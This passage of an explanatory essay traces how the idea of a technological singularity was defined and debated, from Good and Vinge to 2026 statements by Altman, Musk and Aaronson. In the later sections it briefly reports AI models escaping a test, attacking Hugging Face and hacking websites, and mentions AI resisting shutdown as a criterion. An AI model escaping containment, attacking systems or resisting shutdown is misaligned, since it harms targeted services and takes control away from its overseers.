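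In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It taught entrepreneurs and executives to use fast-improving technologies. The Singularity Institute, a separate organisation, was trying to prevent superhuman AI from causing a catastrophe. Newspaper readers could easily mistake the two for branches of the same organisation.

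Engineers gave the idea a mixed reception. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted much of its June 2008 issue to it. Vinge and Hanson both contributed articles. Hanson calculated that if machines sped up growth as much as farming and industry had, the world economy would double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and argued that neuroscientists understood far too little about the brain for anyone to copy one soon.

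The magazine also asked well-known technologists when they expected the singularity. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, said never. He doubted that machines could match everything evolution had given people, such as the use of their hands, even if they became intellectually superior. His doubt counts against a singularity in which machines surpass people at everything, but Good's argument doesn't depend on manual skill, as long as people or other machines build what the first machine designs. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, had a more relevant objection. He thought intelligence depended largely on training and experience, which take time, so machines that designed other machines would not produce a sudden leap.

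In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *Technology Review*. They denied that Kurzweil's law was a law and argued that progress faces a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, they argued, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn more, so understanding slows down, but Kurzweil's prediction requires it to accelerate. They also argued that faster computers would not help without much better software, which they thought engineers would have to either base on a detailed understanding of the brain or invent from nothing. They expected people at the end of the century to be "still wondering if the singularity is near".

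Kurzweil answered that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they supposed, because the genome that specifies it can be compressed to about 50 million bytes. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

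The argument about the genome is weak, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also learns for years after birth. But Allen and Greaves were wrong that engineers would have to understand the brain or invent everything themselves, because machines gained most of their abilities by training on data. The complexity brake may still apply to neuroscience, but it has not stopped machines from doing mathematics that people couldn't.

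By 2011, general magazines were more welcoming to the idea. In February, *Time* published "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which called the singularity a serious hypothesis about the future of life on earth. Two months later, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, the *New Yorker* called it "the 'Matrix' moment" when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, and described Kurzweil's way of talking about it as both ominous and worshipful.

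### Why researchers changed their vocabulary

Researchers who took superhuman AI seriously were by then avoiding the word "singularity". In his 2007 essay on the three schools, Yudkowsky complained that people mashed them together into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning that newspaper readers kept reinventing, which was that some crazy nerds believe something huge and unspecified is about to happen. He preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion", because it refers to one process, without any claim about Moore's law or whether the future is knowable.

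Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), partly because it had many senses and partly because it had picked up "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He thought most of these connotations were irrelevant to his argument.

In December 2012, the Singularity Institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. As part of the deal, it agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Writers never abandoned the term entirely. Chalmers and Thorstad both put "singularity" in the titles of their papers, though each said exactly what he meant by it.

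A narrower term than "the singularity" made it possible to ask specialists a precise question. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and, within five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. They asked machine-learning researchers how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. Of those who answered, 12% said quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Answers to a question about "the singularity" would have been hard to interpret, because respondents could have understood the term differently. The figures are ten years old, and they cover the opinions of specialists, not what the public understands by the word.

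### The word returns

The idea that a singularity had already happened predates 2025. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, in an entry last updated in 2023, reports a view that earlier generations could not have predicted life with the internet and mobile phones, so some version of the singularity has already come and gone. In 2025, people in charge of building AI began to say such things.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Closest meaning |
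|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2025 | Sam Altman | "near the singularity; unclear which side" | A takeoff whose critical moment nobody can identify |
| 23 February 2025 | Elon Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" | A point of no return |
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | A point of no return, followed by rapid progress |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The arrival of AI he once thought a distant dream |
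| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Not stated |
| 15 September 2026 | Scott Aaronson | It "has already started" | AI doing what people had named in advance as warning signs |
| 25 November 2026 | Aaronson | "the beginning of an AI singularity" | The same, perhaps limited to mathematics |
| 6 December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | AI about to invent what people could not |

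Altman's first remark was a six-word story posted online. He explained that it might be about the possibility that we live in a simulation, or about how we can't know when the critical moment of a takeoff happens. On the second reading, he was admitting that he couldn't tell whether that moment had passed, though five months later he announced that it had.

### Past the event horizon

Musk posted his remark a few days after his company xAI released its Grok 3 model. He and Altman both used the image of a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return. Saying that humanity is past it implies that something can no longer be undone, but neither man said what that was or what had made it irreversible.

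In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman takes the event horizon to mean the point at which a machine can improve itself without human help, and argues that nobody has built such a machine. On his reading, Altman's statement was false. But Altman probably didn't mean this, because the essay containing the statement, "The Gentle Singularity", describes AI's contribution to AI research in 2025 as only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

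Altman may have used "event horizon" to mean that nobody could now stop the development of AI. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, which at least shows that a company can do so. Someone who agrees with him could reply that these short pauses don't change where AI development is heading, but they could say that about a pause of any length. The claim would be testable if Altman predicted a specific outcome, such as superintelligence by a certain year even if governments try to prevent it.

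The second half of his sentence, "the takeoff has started", is easier to test, since several years without much progress would refute it. The essay also contains two forecasts that anyone could have made without mentioning a singularity. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out new insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that could do real-world tasks. AI's mathematical discoveries have borne out the first forecast.

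### How gentle can a singularity be?

In his essay, Altman describes the singularity as a process in which "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect. He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". In 2006, Kevin Kelly had used the same fact about exponentials to argue that they contain no singularity. If the curve has no special point, it is hard to see where the event horizon was.

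A singularity could be gradual. Vinge allowed for a soft takeoff lasting years, and Stiegler's story follows a woman who accepts one small improvement after another until she is no longer recognisably human. Both end in a world utterly unlike the old one. Altman is less definite. He writes that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other important ways they will probably be unlike any earlier time. Ulam and von Neumann talked of a point beyond which human affairs "could not continue" as before, whereas Altman's forecast would hold whether or not they continued.

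*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this gradual version with Kurzweil's, which it describes as an unmistakable break. The contrast is a little too sharp, since Kurzweil also reasons from smooth curves and puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level machines. But Quiroz-Gutierrez is right that if the transformation can begin while daily life seems normal, people can treat every new thing AI does as a sign that it has begun.

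### "In the singularity"

Altman made his July 2026 statement on a podcast called *Relentless*, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and said it would be "awesome for the world". He didn't define the singularity, so journalists did it for him, and they disagreed:

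- ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains it as a threshold at which AI can improve itself.
- According to The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*, it is the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results.
- Dominican Republic Post's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* (2026), an article reprinted from Al Jazeera, requires AI both to surpass human intelligence and to enhance itself without help.
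- Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, describes AI that advances too fast for people to understand, predict or control.

Altman's statement could be true by one of these definitions and false by another. Mullick thinks Altman meant the feedback loop in which developers use AI to write software and do research for the next AI, not that machines had become better than people at everything. If so, the statement was true in the weak sense that AI was helping, but AI had also been helping a year earlier.

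The experts reporters consulted disagreed in the same way. Yaniv Romano, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that Altman might be right, because AI had become better than people at solving problems. As an example, he cited a mathematical problem that ChatGPT solved but a person without advanced training could not have. That is an easy standard to meet, since such a person can't solve most problems in mathematics. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Altman was wrong. For Jackson, a singularity requires that people lose control of AI and that AI set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped, but they were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

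Romano and Jackson disagree mainly about the word "singularity", since they could agree about everything the models did. Jackson's definition is easier to confirm or refute, at least in part, because observers could see whether an AI system kept itself running after its owners tried to turn it off. It is also stricter than Good's or Vinge's. For example, an obedient machine that designed ever better machines would meet Good's definition but not Jackson's.

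### Aaronson's test

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was a sceptic in 2008, when he wrote a blog post called "The Singularity Is Far". After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Aaronson (2026) declared in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the singularity had started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He wrote that he still had to unload the dishwasher, but didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

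Unlike Altman, Aaronson proposed a test. He asked whether, if he had been shown the news of the previous few weeks twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He was sure that he would have. He recalled that in 2006 even cautious computer scientists said they would start to worry when AI agents escaped from containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. All of this had now happened, and he objected to people who responded by coming up with a new condition for worrying.

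An advantage of the test is that the person applying it can't adjust the standard to fit the result. It could also have given the opposite answer, since the AI news of 2006 would have failed it. But it measures whether events look the way people expected, and those expectations may have been wrong. Many people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, so someone in 1965 who heard about Deep Blue's victory might well have concluded that an intelligence explosion was beginning.

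Aaronson returned to the subject on 25 November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writing that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped it would "merely" be one for difficult mathematics. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis the week before. Then came proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, and a result about multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers on which AI systems run. OpenAI had shown in October that two matrices with *n* rows and columns can be multiplied in a number of steps that grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4, and it now showed that no method can do better. METR's August survey had found no progress on this problem in 2026.

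That hope is more informative than the declaration because it distinguishes a future in which machines transform a single field, whose results a computer can check, from one in which the change spreads to biology, engineering and AI research itself. People will be able to tell which is happening. Aaronson also remarks that mathematicians may need years to understand the new solutions, although computers have already verified them. This somewhat supports the mild form of Vinge's claim, that progress would become harder to understand, but not the strong form, because Aaronson expects people to understand the solutions eventually.

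### From "in" to "on the eve"

In December, on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said people in San Francisco were right to think that "we are on the eve of the singularity". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity,' warns of risks* (2026) reports this alongside his two earlier statements. Across the three, he placed humanity first past the event horizon, then in the singularity, and then just before it. These can't all be true if "singularity" means the same thing each time.

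Altman's uses of the term are easier to reconcile if its meaning changed. This time he was talking about what the next models might do with enough computing power, such as inventing things that people could not have invented. His examples were chip designs and perhaps space elevators or nanobots. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also expected the end of the common cold, but wouldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029.

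Altman went on to ask governments to limit how fast and how far "full" recursive self-improvement could go, and how much more intelligent than people AI could become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He was not confident that companies could begin such self-improvement without something going wrong. He was treating Vinge's prediction horizon as something governments could choose not to cross, which is hard to square with already being past an event horizon. Altman added that the limits need not last forever, because people would become smarter too.

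### What does saying it do?

Critics suspect that people who use the term benefit from it. A company that claims to have reached the singularity is also claiming that its product is the most important in history, and ABC News points out that the stock market and the wider economy now depend on AI spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026) describes a fierce online argument about whether Altman's statement was hype or a warning. In December Altman said that the outlook made it hard "to price things in the traditional way", a belief that would help anyone selling shares at high prices. A motive to exaggerate doesn't show that he was wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for independent evidence.

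Klainerman worries more about fear, which he expects to produce a movement demanding a complete halt to AI research. He thinks people in AI treat superintelligence both as a Holy Grail and as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with", and he traces warnings of extinction to Vinge's 1983 article. He also thinks confident predictions are demoralising young mathematicians.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that such talk protects companies from control. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made singularitarianism the S in an acronym for seven overlapping movements, which they blame for the race to build human-level AI. They argue that developers use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. The phrase "past the event horizon" could have this effect by making AI development seem unstoppable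 and regulation therefore pointless. Jackson advised reporters to worry less about the singularity and more about whether people govern AI systems well and keep them under control.

In July 2026, Sam Altman used the term while criticising rival companies' frightening visions of the future. In December he used it while asking for limits, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wanted AI companies to agree on them together. His vocabulary had changed much less than what he wanted people to do, so the year's record doesn't support a simple view of the word's effect on regulation.

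Some people with no AI company to promote also defend the word. Aaronson uses it because he thinks people who laughed at the prophecy should admit it when the prophesied events arrive. He grants that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, but says that people now have to believe only "the front-page news".

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) defends the claim in its title on the ground that AI is producing new knowledge and people are using some of it to build better AI. Bauschard says this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". This is historically wrong, because Ulam's sentence doesn't mention such a loop and Vinge's *Omni* article made the end of human understanding the central point. It is a fair description of what Good had in mind. But most of Bauschard's examples are discoveries that nobody will use to improve AI, such as a historian's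 use of AI to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The best candidate is the matrix result, but even that describes how the work grows for extremely large grids, and the methods with the lowest known powers have so far been too cumbersome to run on real chips.
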